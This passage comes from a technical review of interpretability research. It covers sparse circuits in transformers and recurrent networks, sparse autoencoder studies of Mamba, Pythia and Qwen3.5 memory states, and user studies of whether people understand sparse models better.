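| Model | Text used to write the rule | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code, sparse | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
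| Simple stories, sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Simple stories, dense | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The Python model comes from Gao and colleagues, and the two story models come from Drori. The story models are the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text, but Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim did not select them for equal loss, so this is not a test at equal accuracy. Single weights in sparse models also tend to have larger effects, which makes rules about them easier to test. That can't explain the whole difference, because sparse models also did better among weights with similar effects.

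Only the change in loss determined whether these rules passed, and no person judged them. When other language models wrote the rules, the pass rates differed by up to about 30 percentage points, but the order of the four models stayed the same. A passing rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it does.

The successful rules can still be informative. One neuron in the Python model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. The rules for these weights separate one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, a distinction that the neuron's overall activity does not show.

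### What changes in a recurrent network

A transformer applies each weight to every token, but a route from an input to an output passes through any one layer only once. In a recurrent network, the same weight can act at every step along a route. Suppose a recurrent network closes strings with a single linear unit,

h_t = h_{t−1} + x_t

where x_t is 1 for an opening double mark, −1 for an opening single mark and 0 otherwise. The sign of h_t determines the closing mark. This circuit has three edges: one from the input, one from the unit to itself and one to the output. If the string has to close 50 steps after it opens, the route from the opening mark to the output uses the middle edge 50 times. Counting distinct weights gives 3, and counting uses gives 52. The first number is a better guide to how much a person has to learn, because the rule is the same at every step. The second matters more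 when someone wants to trace a particular mistake.

Removing units is also riskier in a recurrent network than in a transformer. The transformer's attention head can reread the opening mark, but the recurrent unit has to preserve its value throughout the string. Suppose freezing the other units at their averages changes this unit's input by 0.02 at each step. After 50 steps, the errors add up to 1, which is as large as the stored signal. A search might then keep extra units to correct the drift, and the circuit would look more complicated than the method it carries out. If the unit kept only 90 percent of its value at each step, the error would never exceed 0.2, but the signal would shrink to about 0.005 after 50 steps. A recurrent circuit should therefore also be tested on longer sequences than those used to find it.

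The rules for single weights would need changes too. Restoring a recurrent weight at some steps doesn't repair a state damaged earlier, and the benefit of restoring it can last into steps where the rule is false. The rules would also have to refer to events further back. Even in the sparse transformer, the best rule for one weight involved in closing strings scored −0.98 when it could use only the current token, and 0.83 when it could use the eight before it. In the example above, the unit's connection to itself matters throughout an open string, however long the string is.

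I found no comparison of circuits in dense and sparse recurrent networks with equal loss, though one may exist. Suitable networks are not hard to train. In their speech experiments, Narang and colleagues trained a pruned network that performed almost as well as a dense one with six times as many parameters. Their gradual pruning is also closer to Gao and colleagues' method than to pruning a finished network. Researchers could test both networks on a simple choice between two letters, find a circuit in each at the same task loss, and count the units and edges. The pruned network has fewer connections but more units, so its circuit might be smaller by one count and larger by the other.

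## Can sparse components be found in recurrent language models trained without sparsity?

Today's recurrent language models have dense weights, and retraining them with sparse ones would be expensive. Researchers can instead leave a trained model unchanged and look for sparse components in its activations. They usually use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second model trained to rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few learned components.

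### Superposition

The main reason to expect sparse components is superposition, in which each feature has its own direction and the directions overlap. Suppose two units store three features in directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, the inner products of the state with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU turns these into 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If the first two are both present, the inner products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features appear at half their true strength.

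Such errors are rare if the features are sparse. If each feature is present in 1 percent of tokens, independently of the others, only about 1 percent of the tokens with any feature have more than one. A network can therefore store many sparse features in few units with few errors, but a person who looks at one unit sees a mixture of features. To separate them, we have to find the few active features among many candidates, which is the sparse recovery problem again.

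### An autoencoder as one step of ISTA

An SAE has an encoder, which computes a code f from the activations x, and a dictionary D, which turns the code back into activations:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b)

x̂ = Df

In the basic version, training adjusts W_enc, b and D to make x̂ close to x while an ℓ1 penalty keeps f sparse.

The encoder has the same form as a single ISTA step that starts from a zero code and allows no negative entries. The term for the previous code then disappears, and soft-thresholding reduces to a shifted ReLU. Since the activations are observed directly, there is no measurement matrix, and the first step gives

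h = ReLU( (1/α)Dᵀx − λ/α )

This is exactly an SAE encoder with W_enc = (1/α)Dᵀ and every entry of b equal to −λ/α. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (2022) groups ISTA and its learned versions with other methods that train a model to predict the solutions of an optimisation problem.

An SAE applies sparse recovery to a network after training, whereas the SISTA-RNN has it built in. The SAE also has to learn its dictionary, which introduces ambiguities, and it usually treats each token's activations separately, without SISTA's prediction from the previous step. The SAE's parameters can be interpreted as parts of a sparse model of the activations, but that model doesn't describe how the network computes them.

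Stopping after one step leaves out the mutual inhibition between atoms. In the earlier example of two atoms with an inner product of 0.9, the first ISTA step gave the code (0.45, 0.40) instead of the best code, (0.9, 0). An SAE with tied weights would make the same mistake of activating both atoms. Most SAEs avoid some of these errors by learning the encoder separately from the dictionary. With two atoms in two dimensions, the encoder can learn a row that responds only to the second atom. With more atoms than dimensions, no linear encoder can do this for every atom.

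*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes this as trading precision for speed, since an SAE computes its code in one pass instead of solving a new optimization problem for each input. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap disappears only if the encoder is flexible enough and trained well enough to return an optimal code for every activation.

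Better inference doesn't seem to solve the main problem, though. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reviews experiments that kept an SAE's dictionary fixed and ran further ISTA steps. This improved reconstruction but barely changed probe scores, which measure how well the components predict known properties of the text. In controlled experiments, running FISTA on fixed dictionaries also failed to recover the missing features, which suggests that the learned dictionary is a bottleneck. However, more careful inference did make interventions on the language model Pythia-160M more selective.

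### Comparing Mamba with a transformer

Mamba is a recurrent language model with linear state updates. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared its features with those of Pythia-160M, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text. They trained an SAE on the residual stream after every layer, 24 for Mamba and 12 for Pythia. Each SAE had 24,576 features for a vector of 768 numbers.

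They then ran both models on a million tokens and recorded when each feature was active and how strongly. For every Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature whose activations correlated most with its own. To see how much of any mismatch came from the architecture, they repeated the matching with a second Pythia trained from a different random seed, and with a second set of SAEs trained on the original Pythia.

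| Source of the matching features | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.74 |
| Pythia with a different random seed | 0.76 |
| Same Pythia, second set of SAEs | 0.81 |

Changing the architecture made little more difference than changing the seed. More than 30 percent of Pythia's features had a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95. Individual neurons had almost no counterparts, so comparing neurons alone would have missed the similarity between SAE features. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on RWKV, another recurrent language model, and found slightly lower correlations.

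However, the averages make the method look better than it is. The best matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark, and two models that read the same tokens would almost certainly share those. More complex features typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, and features with correlations below 0.2 were mostly uninterpretable. Mamba also has twice as many layers as Pythia, so there were about 590,000 candidates for each match in Mamba, compared with about 295,000 in a Pythia model. Wang and colleagues caution that SAEs may find only some of a model's true features, or combinations of them.

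The bigger limitation for recurrent networks is that the SAEs analysed the vectors passed between layers, not the recurrent state. Similar vectors could come from quite different states. Wang and colleagues examined the state separately, without SAEs, in a task where the model reads a pair of tokens, A B, and must predict B when A appears again. They replaced one layer's state with the state from a text in which a different token followed the first A. Doing this in layer 17 lowered B's score by 8 to 10 points, compared with at most about 2 in any other layer.

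Further tests showed that B enters this state one token late. A short convolution, which combines a few neighbouring tokens, writes both A and B into the state at the token after B. A label based on the token where the write occurs would therefore be wrong.

*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) also compares SAE features across the two architectures, using a smaller Pythia. The SAEs have 12,288 features for Mamba and 32,768 for Pythia, which the paper acknowledges as a confound.

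### Components shaped like a memory write

A more direct approach is to look for components in the recurrent state itself. Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, a single-author preprint from May 2026, did this for several models, mainly Qwen3.5-0.8B. Many of its layers use Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design whose state is a matrix S. At each token, the layer updates it by

S_t = α_t (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) S_{t−1} + β_t k_t v_tᵀ

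This is a correctable memory, like Kimi Delta Attention. The term in brackets removes part of what the state stored under the key k_t, and the forget gate α_t shrinks the rest. The last term writes the new value v_t with strength β_t.

The product k vᵀ is a rank-1 matrix whose rows are all multiples of v. If k is (1, 0) and v is (2, 3), the rows are (2, 3) and (0, 0). At a later token, the model reads the state with a query. The query (1, 0) matches the key and returns (2, 3), the query (0.6, 0.8) returns (1.2, 1.8), and the query (0, 1) returns (0, 0).

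An SAE trained on the residual stream can't replace such a write because its components are vectors, not matrices. An SAE could instead treat the state's 128 × 128 entries as one long vector, but each of its components, reshaped into a matrix, would generally mix several writes. For example, a write whose key and value are both (1, 0) and a write whose key and value are both (0, 1) add up to the identity matrix, which no single write can produce. Young therefore restricted each atom to a rank-1 matrix built from two vectors of 128 numbers, so an atom needs 256 numbers instead of 16,384.

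In the main case, one head in layer 9, the SAE had 2,048 atoms and used about 32 at a time. Young trained it to reconstruct the state, which contains the remains of all earlier writes, so the training didn't require any atom to match a single write. The replacement test checks whether an atom can replace a write. At a position where the SAE is active, Young took the atom with the largest coefficient and ran the model three times: with that atom in place of the model's write, with the write deleted, and with a random atom of the same size. The score is the KL divergence between the resulting next-token probabilities and the original ones, where 0 means no change.

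| Model and layer | Positions | Median KL, atom | Median KL, deletion | Median KL, random | Atom closer than deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 1 | 1,500 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 9 | 1,851 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 | 91.2% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 17 | 1,500 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 | 92.3% |
| Mamba-2-370M, layer 24 | 2,500 | 0.97 | 1.62 | 2.32 | 88.1% |

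Using the atom did less damage than deletion at 92.4 percent of the 4,851 positions in Qwen3.5-0.8B. The layer 9 positions come from only eight atoms, but a wider test with 87 atoms averaged 89.8 percent, and results were similar for other heads in the layer. Mamba-2 writes to its state differently, so Young shaped the atoms for that model to match.

### What beating deletion proves

The result shows that a learned atom carries some information about how the write affects the prediction. Its direction must matter, because random atoms of the same size usually did worse than deletion.

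But an atom that restored only a tenth of the write's effect would usually beat deletion. The atoms were partial substitutes for the write, and often poor ones. In layers 1 and 17, the median KL with the atom was still about 70 percent of the median with deletion, and in layer 9, where the atoms did best, it was 37 percent. In the wider test on layer 9, replacing the write with the atom still changed the model's most likely next token at about 40 percent of positions, compared with 63 to 70 percent under deletion.

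It is also unclear why the replacement works. Young sorted the 316 active atoms into 222 that resemble the model's writes and 94 that barely do. Both groups beat deletion about equally often, at 91.4 and 89.0 percent. Even in the first group, the typical cosine between atom and write was only 0.26, where 1 means the same direction. At the best possible scale, such an atom accounts for only 7 percent of the write's squared length. If the atoms work, they must match the few aspects of the write that later layers use.

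At its usual small size, one atom from the second group gave a lower KL than deletion at 94 percent of positions. When Young enlarged it to the size of the model's write, the KL rose to 13 times that of deletion. A harder control would insert the head's average write, or an atom that is active elsewhere but not at the position being tested. If that also gave a lower KL than deletion, the choice of atom would matter less than the results suggest.

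The effect sizes are hard to reconcile with another result in the same preprint. Deleting a single write in the replacement test produced a median KL of 1.09, but deleting the write in the same layer everywhere an atom from the first group was active raised the loss by only 0.005 bits per token in 20 passages.

Young also derived a formula for how an atom changes the score of a token later in the text. If the atom has key a and value b, then

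change in score ≈ G (a · q)(b · u)

where q is the later query, u is the token's output vector, and G describes how much of the write remains. The formula is easy to interpret, since it separates whether a later token reads the atom from what it reads. It accounted for 98 percent of the variation in the main case, but the appendix explains that Young fitted G separately for each combination of prompt, atom and token. When Young used the formula to choose a direction that should raise a given token's score, the score moved the right way in 84.6 percent of trials, while the predicted and measured sizes had a correlation of only 0.16.

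Writing such directions into three consecutive positions, at three times the normal write strength, made tokens that initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th appear in all 300 continuations, up from a third. This shows that edits to the memory can steer a recurrent model, but it isn't evidence for the atoms, because the directions came from the model's own output matrices. The same edit had no effect in Mamba-2.

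In a different experiment, Young did use learned components, amplifying those most active at sentence boundaries in the larger Qwen3.5-4B. The average number of line breaks fell from 16.8 to 11.2. Someone who knew only that these components respond to sentence boundaries might have expected more line breaks. A similar attempt with proper nouns in another layer had no effect.

### Where the method fails

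In the main case, 1,732 of the 2,048 atoms were never active on the validation text. That leaves 316 atoms to describe a state with 16,384 entries. Superposition would require more components than dimensions, so this dictionary is far too small to list everything the state might hold.

The replacement test also failed on several models. On Qwen3.5-4B, atoms beat deletion at 48 percent of 600 positions, which is no better than chance. Reconstruction was not the problem, since the SAE for the 4B model had a lower error than the one for the 0.8B model. This is direct evidence that an SAE can reconstruct a memory well without finding components that work in the model. (One of the preprint's appendices gives a success rate above 89 percent for the whole range of Qwen3.5 sizes, which contradicts this result.)

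In DeltaNet, an earlier design without the forget gate, a few atoms matched the direction of the model's writes almost perfectly (median cosine 0.997), but they beat deletion only 48.3 percent of the time. Young suggests that without forgetting, old writes dominate the state, so the atoms capture the average direction of past writes rather than the direction of the latest write.

The rank-1 design may not be necessary either. Young trained an ordinary SAE on the flattened state and reduced its output to the nearest rank-1 matrix. In the main case, this beat deletion 91.36 percent of the time, compared with 91.25 percent for WriteSAE. The rank-1 design did help in Mamba-2, where WriteSAE beat deletion 82.9 percent of the time, compared with 76.3 percent for the ordinary SAE. In RWKV-7, both methods beat deletion less than 50 percent of the time.

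### Different runs find different components

When Young retrained the SAE with other random seeds, fewer than 1 percent of the atoms matched an atom in another run with a cosine above 0.9. The number of atoms in each group varied by only 4 to 12 percent. We can therefore say roughly how many atoms resemble writes, but an explanation that refers to a specific atom, such as atom 412, applies only to one training run.

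The directions found in these runs differed by more than order or sign. If the state had one correct set of sparse components and the method reliably found it, the runs would agree. Apparently, several different dictionaries can describe the same state about equally well.

The two sets of SAEs that Wang and colleagues trained on the same Pythia model agreed much better, with an average correlation of 0.81. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Wang and colleagues compared when features were active, while Young compared their directions and used a strict cutoff. Two features can be active on the same tokens and still point in different directions. Wang and colleagues also trained their SAEs on the residual stream, which may be easier to decompose consistently than a recurrent state.

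### Simpler baselines and missed examples

Readable components may also come from the method or the text rather than from anything the model learned. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with the neurons in the feed-forward layers of five transformer models. One test measures how accurately a classifier can detect a property of the text, such as its sentiment, from a few features.

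| Model | SAE | Model's own neurons | Transformer with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.846 | 0.827 | 0.798 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.879 | 0.876 | 0.837 |

The SAE did slightly better than the neurons, but even a transformer that had learned nothing scored within about 0.05 of the SAE, so much of the score evidently comes from the text itself. Ye and colleagues found similar overall results on other measures of interpretability, and the neurons were less likely than the SAE to split one simple concept among several features.

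Training the dictionary may also matter less than expected. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs in which either the encoder or the dictionary kept its random starting values. When a classifier used five features, these SAEs scored only 3 to 8 percent below fully trained ones. A similar check would be useful for WriteSAE, whose random control inserts an arbitrary atom. An SAE with a frozen random dictionary could instead select the most suitable of its 2,048 atoms at each position. If those atoms also beat deletion, the learned atoms' success would be less impressive.

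A feature with a clear label can also miss many of the cases that the label covers. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) collected texts that activated a feature, had a language model write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts activated it. Their main analysis used an SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, also a transformer. Most features did well, but of 1,347 that were easy to interpret, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts.

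Human judges couldn't distinguish 79 percent of the generated texts that failed from the real examples, compared with 83 percent for other real examples, so poor generated texts don't explain the failures. Tian and colleagues also found that larger SAEs had less sensitive features on average. Low sensitivity would be a serious problem for anyone who used an SAE feature as an alarm, because the feature could fail to activate on the kind of text it seemed to detect.

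### Information stored in magnitudes

All these methods assume that each feature has its own direction and that the state is the sum of the directions for the features present, which is a form of the linear representation hypothesis. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found recurrent networks that don't work this way. They trained GRUs to read up to nine random tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, and then repeat them in order. The smallest had 48 units and repeated 95 percent of the sequences perfectly.

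The small networks appear to store a token's position in the size of its contribution. As a simplified example, give each token one direction, and let its size be 1 in the first position, 0.1 in the second and 0.01 in the third. The sequence a, b, c becomes

h = e_a + 0.1 e_b + 0.01 e_c

where e_a is the direction for a. The sequence b, a, c uses the same directions with different sizes. To repeat the sequence, the network outputs the token with the largest contribution. It receives that token back as its next input, removes its contribution from the state, and moves on to the next largest. Csordás and colleagues compare this to peeling an onion.

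They tested the idea by editing the state to replace one token with another. They added the new token's direction minus the old token's, scaled for the token's position, and checked whether the network then repeated the edited sequence. They compared this with edits that assume a separate set of directions for each position, or for each pair of neighbouring tokens. The table shows the percentage of successful edits.

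| Assumed form of storage | 48 units | 64 units | 128 units | 256 units | 512 units | 1,024 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate directions for each position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Separate directions for each pair | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Sizes that depend on position | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

In networks with 48 or 64 units, only the edits based on size worked. The larger networks also had separate directions, as the linear hypothesis predicts. The size-based edits probably work in the larger networks too because the gates in those networks also close in order as the sequence progresses, and the edits can reproduce this.

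An SAE would have trouble with the small networks. In the example, no direction means "b is in second position". An atom for b would have a coefficient of 0.1, which looks like weak evidence for b, although b is just as certain as a. If a appeared in both of the first two positions, its atom would have a coefficient of 1.1, which looks like slightly stronger evidence for a. The sparsity penalty adds another problem, because a threshold of 0.05 would delete the third token. If the directions are at right angles, the first token accounts for 99 percent of the state's squared length, so an SAE could lose the other two tokens and still have very little reconstruction error.

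Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that their task is very simple and that this kind of storage suits only sequences that the network recalls in order. They suspect that the same kind of storage could also appear in state-space models such as Mamba, but they didn't test any. Large language models have far more units than the networks in the study, but they also need to store far more information.

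Forgetting alone makes older writes smaller in the recurrent layers of current models. If the forget gate in Gated DeltaNet stays at 0.9, a write shrinks to 12 percent of its original size after 20 tokens. An SAE that describes the state with 32 atoms will tend to represent recent writes rather than older ones, even if a later query could still retrieve the older ones. The small GRUs would be a useful test for any method meant to handle this, because we know which tokens their state has to contain.

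## Do people understand sparse models better?

Most tests of sparse networks don't involve people. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, for example, scored their rules about weights without testing whether anyone could use them. To find out whether sparsity helps people, researchers have to give them a model and a task to do with it.

The main measures of understanding are how well people predict the model's output (simulation), whether they notice its errors, whether they can correct them, and how long they take. An explanation can help with one of these but not another. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), 173 people guessed how a text classifier would classify reviews, then edited the reviews to make it less confident. None of the explanations improved their guesses, but the coefficients of a simple model and an overall explanation of a transformer helped them lower the model's confidence.

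Other studies measure which explanations people prefer. In *Intrinsic User-Centric Interpretability through Global Mixture of Experts* (2024), 56 teachers preferred InterpretCC to two other interpretable models on four of five criteria, including usefulness and conciseness. InterpretCC uses only a few features for each prediction. One sample explanation in *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) names two features of a student's behaviour and states that the model used only those. Teachers may well like such a statement, but their preference doesn't show whether they could predict the model's output for another student.

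### Two features or eight

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and its coefficients were either shown or hidden. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment. The two models gave the same rounded predictions for the typical apartments, so any difference between groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

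The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 in each of these four groups and a fifth group with no model. After ten practice apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict for a new one, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. The table uses figures from the 2021 version of the paper and shows average errors, in thousands of dollars, for ten typical apartments. The apartments sold for about $1.2 million on average.

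| Model | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Distance of own estimate from the model's | Error in own estimate of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible, 2 features | 132 | 155 | 233 |
| Visible, 8 features | 261 | 164 | 248 |
| Hidden, 2 features | 206 | 144 | 232 |
| Hidden, 8 features | 239 | 151 | 234 |
| No model | – | – | 331 |

Sparsity helped people simulate the model. People who saw two coefficients made errors about half as large as those of people who saw eight. But people who saw eight coefficients did worse than those who saw none, so showing every parameter does not by itself help people predict a model's output.

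The other measures did not improve. The model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have done better by staying closer to its predictions. Participants given the visible two-feature model stayed no closer to its predictions than those given the hidden eight-feature model, although they reported slightly more confidence in their model.

To test whether people notice errors, the researchers added two unusual apartments at the end. The model adds $350,000 for each bathroom, however small the apartment is, so it overprices a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the coefficients stayed closer to this inflated price than people who couldn't. The number of features seemed to make little difference.

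A second experiment, with 750 people and prices divided by ten, produced the same pattern on all three measures. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, then revised their estimates. The researchers measured its influence by the weight of advice:

|final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who moves from $1 million to $1.2 million after seeing a prediction of $1.4 million has gone halfway to the prediction, which is a weight of 0.5. Again, there was no significant difference between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one. This time, seeing the coefficients did not make people worse at correcting the model's errors.

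Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had two explanations for the change. The coefficients might distract people from the odd layout of an apartment, or people who had just simulated the model well might stick to the high price they had worked out, in which case good simulation would make error detection worse. The fourth experiment, with 800 people, removed the simulation step and used only the two-feature model. People who saw the coefficients still corrected the model less, but the difference was no longer significant when a message warned them that the apartment was unusual. This supports the first explanation and suggests a simple remedy, though it requires software that can recognise unusual cases.

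These experiments tested laypeople on one kind of model. The researchers themselves found the visible coefficients useful, because they could tell from the large coefficient for bathrooms which apartments would expose the model's errors. Experts with time to study a sparse model might benefit in the same way.

### Length and new concepts

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) varied several kinds of size other than the number of features. It used sets of if-then rules about food and medicine for imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants predicted a recommendation, checked one, or judged whether changing an observation would change the answer. The researchers recruited 900 people and analysed data from 367, mainly because they excluded those who failed the practice questions.

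The table shows the estimated effect of each change on the time taken for a correct answer, in seconds.

| Change to the explanation | Medicine | Food |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 | +1.0 |
| One more term in each line's conclusion | +2.4 | +1.6 |
| One more new concept | +6.0 | +5.9 |
| Concepts written out within the rules instead of defined separately | −13.0 | −7.9 |
| One more repetition of each condition | +1.9 | +0.9 |

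Going from two lines to ten therefore adds about 8 or 9 seconds, while going from one new concept to five adds about 24. The effect of length was significant in only one of the two domains, and the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which. Repetition had no significant effect. People's satisfaction mostly followed the same pattern as their speed. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), an earlier study that used only the checking task, also found that added complexity slowed people down and made them less satisfied.

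None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they asked participants to put accuracy first, so difficulty made them slower rather than less accurate. The practice test also left only people who could already do the tasks, which would make a drop in accuracy harder to detect.

Counting connections doesn't measure the effort of learning new concepts. Each meaningful hidden unit in a recurrent network is a new concept that the reader has to learn, so a network with three cleanly separated units might take longer to follow than one long formula that uses only familiar inputs.

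### The case for fewer inputs

One of Rudin and colleagues' arguments for sparsity is that people can handle only seven items at once, give or take two. Fewer inputs also make it easier to find typing errors and to work out what would happen if one input changed. COMPAS, the program that predicts reoffending, can require more than 130 inputs. If each entry independently has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, a form with 130 entries has a 73 percent chance of containing at least one error, compared with 5 percent for a form with five entries. Some practitioners in healthcare and criminal justice also have to memorise the model they use, so it has to be short. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) similarly argues that a model's reasoning is easier to track when it uses few features.

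The simulation results support this argument, as does a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) reports that people in that study were most accurate when an explanation contained at most eight concepts, and that the largest group preferred fewer than 16. Lage and colleagues found no comparable drop in accuracy as the rules grew from two lines to ten, perhaps because participants could reread them and didn't have to remember them.

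Rudin and colleagues also warn that more sparsity doesn't always make a model more interpretable, because people resist explanations that seem too simple for the subject. For a loan decision, several small models, one for the length of a person's credit history and another for past defaults, might be clearer than one very short model. This fits their view that the right constraints depend on the domain. They also hold that an interpretable model should let people decide whether to trust it, which may mean trusting it less. If so, the two-feature model could still be interpretable even though participants followed it no more closely. Their failure to notice the overpriced apartment is harder to reconcile with the model being interpretable.

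### When a short model misleads

A person can understand a sparse model and still draw the wrong conclusions from it. Suppose an outcome is the sum of two inputs, y = x₁ + x₂, and the inputs are almost always equal. The sparse model y = 2x₁ then predicts y almost perfectly. A reader might conclude that x₂ doesn't matter and that raising x₁ by 1 raises y by 2. Both conclusions are wrong, because the model's coefficient on x₁ includes the effect of x₂.

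A sparse model can hide the overlap between correlated inputs, but keeping those inputs can also confuse people. The eight-feature housing model had a negative coefficient for the total number of rooms, to account for the overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that some participants took this for a mistake.

Pruned recurrent networks are likely to have the first problem. For example, someone reading the wiring diagram of a network pruned with noise-prune could easily credit one unit with an effect that several units used to share.

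A short model is also hard to use if nobody can name its parts. Bathrooms and floor area are familiar, but a learned atom or hidden unit has no name until someone works out what it represents. *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026) presents a way to choose features that are understandable as well as informative, and reports a study in which people said which explanations they understood better.

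Familiar variable names may not be enough to make a sparse model understandable. *On the definition and importance of interpretability in scientific machine learning* (2025) argues that a sparse equation isn't necessarily interpretable without prior knowledge of the mechanism. From an equation such as u = aF − bF², with positive a and b, we can work out that u starts to fall when F exceeds a/(2b). That may be enough for an engineer who needs to know when u will fall, but it doesn't give a scientist the reason u falls.

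### Why memory makes the task harder

In the housing and alien studies, participants could see everything they needed on the screen. To simulate a recurrent network, a person has to work out the hidden state from earlier inputs and remember it. Tracing a computer program by hand is similar. *The Role of Working Memory in Program Tracing* (2021) notes that a program's variables are intangible, so people have to remember them. It cites earlier research in which students remembered "at most one value for all the variables in the program". Even a network with two hidden units might therefore be too hard to simulate without pen and paper.

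A sparse update rule can be easy to state but tedious to apply. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), 1,000 people simulated decision trees, logistic regressions and neural networks. The paper measures a model's size by the number of operations. In a recurrent network, this number grows with every step of the sequence, while the number of weights stays the same.

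Two equally sparse rules can also differ in how long a person's mistake lasts. In the Q-learning agent, each update keeps 70 percent of the old value, so if a person misremembers the value by 0.1, the error shrinks to about 0.02 after five more choices of that side. In the accumulator that counts pulses, a miscount stays until the total reaches its bound. The accumulator has fewer variables, but people might make more mistakes with it on long sequences.

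One alternative is to give people a simpler model to follow. *Beyond Sparsity* (2017) trains deep models so that small decision trees, which it calls "human-simulatable", approximate them well. It applies this method to HIV treatment, sepsis treatment and speech. The trees may be easier to follow than a hidden state, but a person who simulates a tree correctly will still mispredict the network wherever the tree disagrees with it.

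### What a fair test would involve

A search found no user studies of unfolded, pruned or bottlenecked recurrent networks, though some may exist. The closest match was *DeepSeer* (2023), which tested a tool for explaining and debugging RNNs by abstracting their hidden states. Each participant used one tool on one network, answered questions about the network's behaviour, and then had ten minutes to debug five wrong predictions. The study compared tools rather than sparse and dense networks, though its tasks would also suit sparse networks.

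A fair test should keep the predictions the same, as the housing experiments did. Researchers can do this with a linear recurrent network by rewriting it in other coordinates, which leaves its predictions unchanged. One group could see the earlier two-unit network with four recurrent weights, another could see the same network rewritten so that the units don't interact, and a third could see only inputs and outputs. When comparing sparsity, the researchers would have to count the input and output weights too. For larger networks, they would need sparse and dense versions with equal accuracy, and test sequences on which both give the same answers.

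Participants could first predict the output for sequences of, say, 5, 20 and 50 steps. Some of these outputs should depend on an early input, because otherwise participants could do well by looking only at the latest input. They could then judge whether changing an early input would change the final output.

The error test should include unusual sequences on which the network fails, such as the long nested lists that the bracket circuit of Gao and colleagues got wrong. Some participants should receive a warning about unusual sequences, and some should give their own answer first, because both conditions seemed to matter in the housing experiments. *Clarity* (2026) used a related task in which people saw up to 70 concepts from an image model and judged whether its answer was correct. For a recurrent network, researchers could show participants the active units at each step.

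To test whether people can correct a model, a study could ask participants to choose a connection to remove, predict the effect, and then run the altered network. This would also show whether the explanation was faithful to the network. Another group should get an equally tidy explanation taken from a different network. If that group did just as well, the first group's success would not be due to the content of its explanation.

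Researchers should report time and accuracy separately. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), people tried to identify an artificial agent's goal from explanations of its behaviour. The correlation between the total time they took and their accuracy was only 0.325.

If the study also asks people to interpret individual units, it should cover many of them. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) resampled human judgments of 80 units from a vision model to compare smaller study designs. Scores had a standard deviation of 0.014 with 30 units, and 0.028 with all 80 units but only one image and three trials per unit.

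The choice of participants depends on what the network is for. Laypeople could follow a network that chooses between two options, but a network that monitors patients needs clinicians, who know what the inputs mean. The housing experiments had 150 to 250 online participants per group, and recruiting that many clinicians would be difficult. Each clinician could instead work with both sparse and dense networks in random order, much as each participant in Lage and colleagues' study saw several versions of an explanation.
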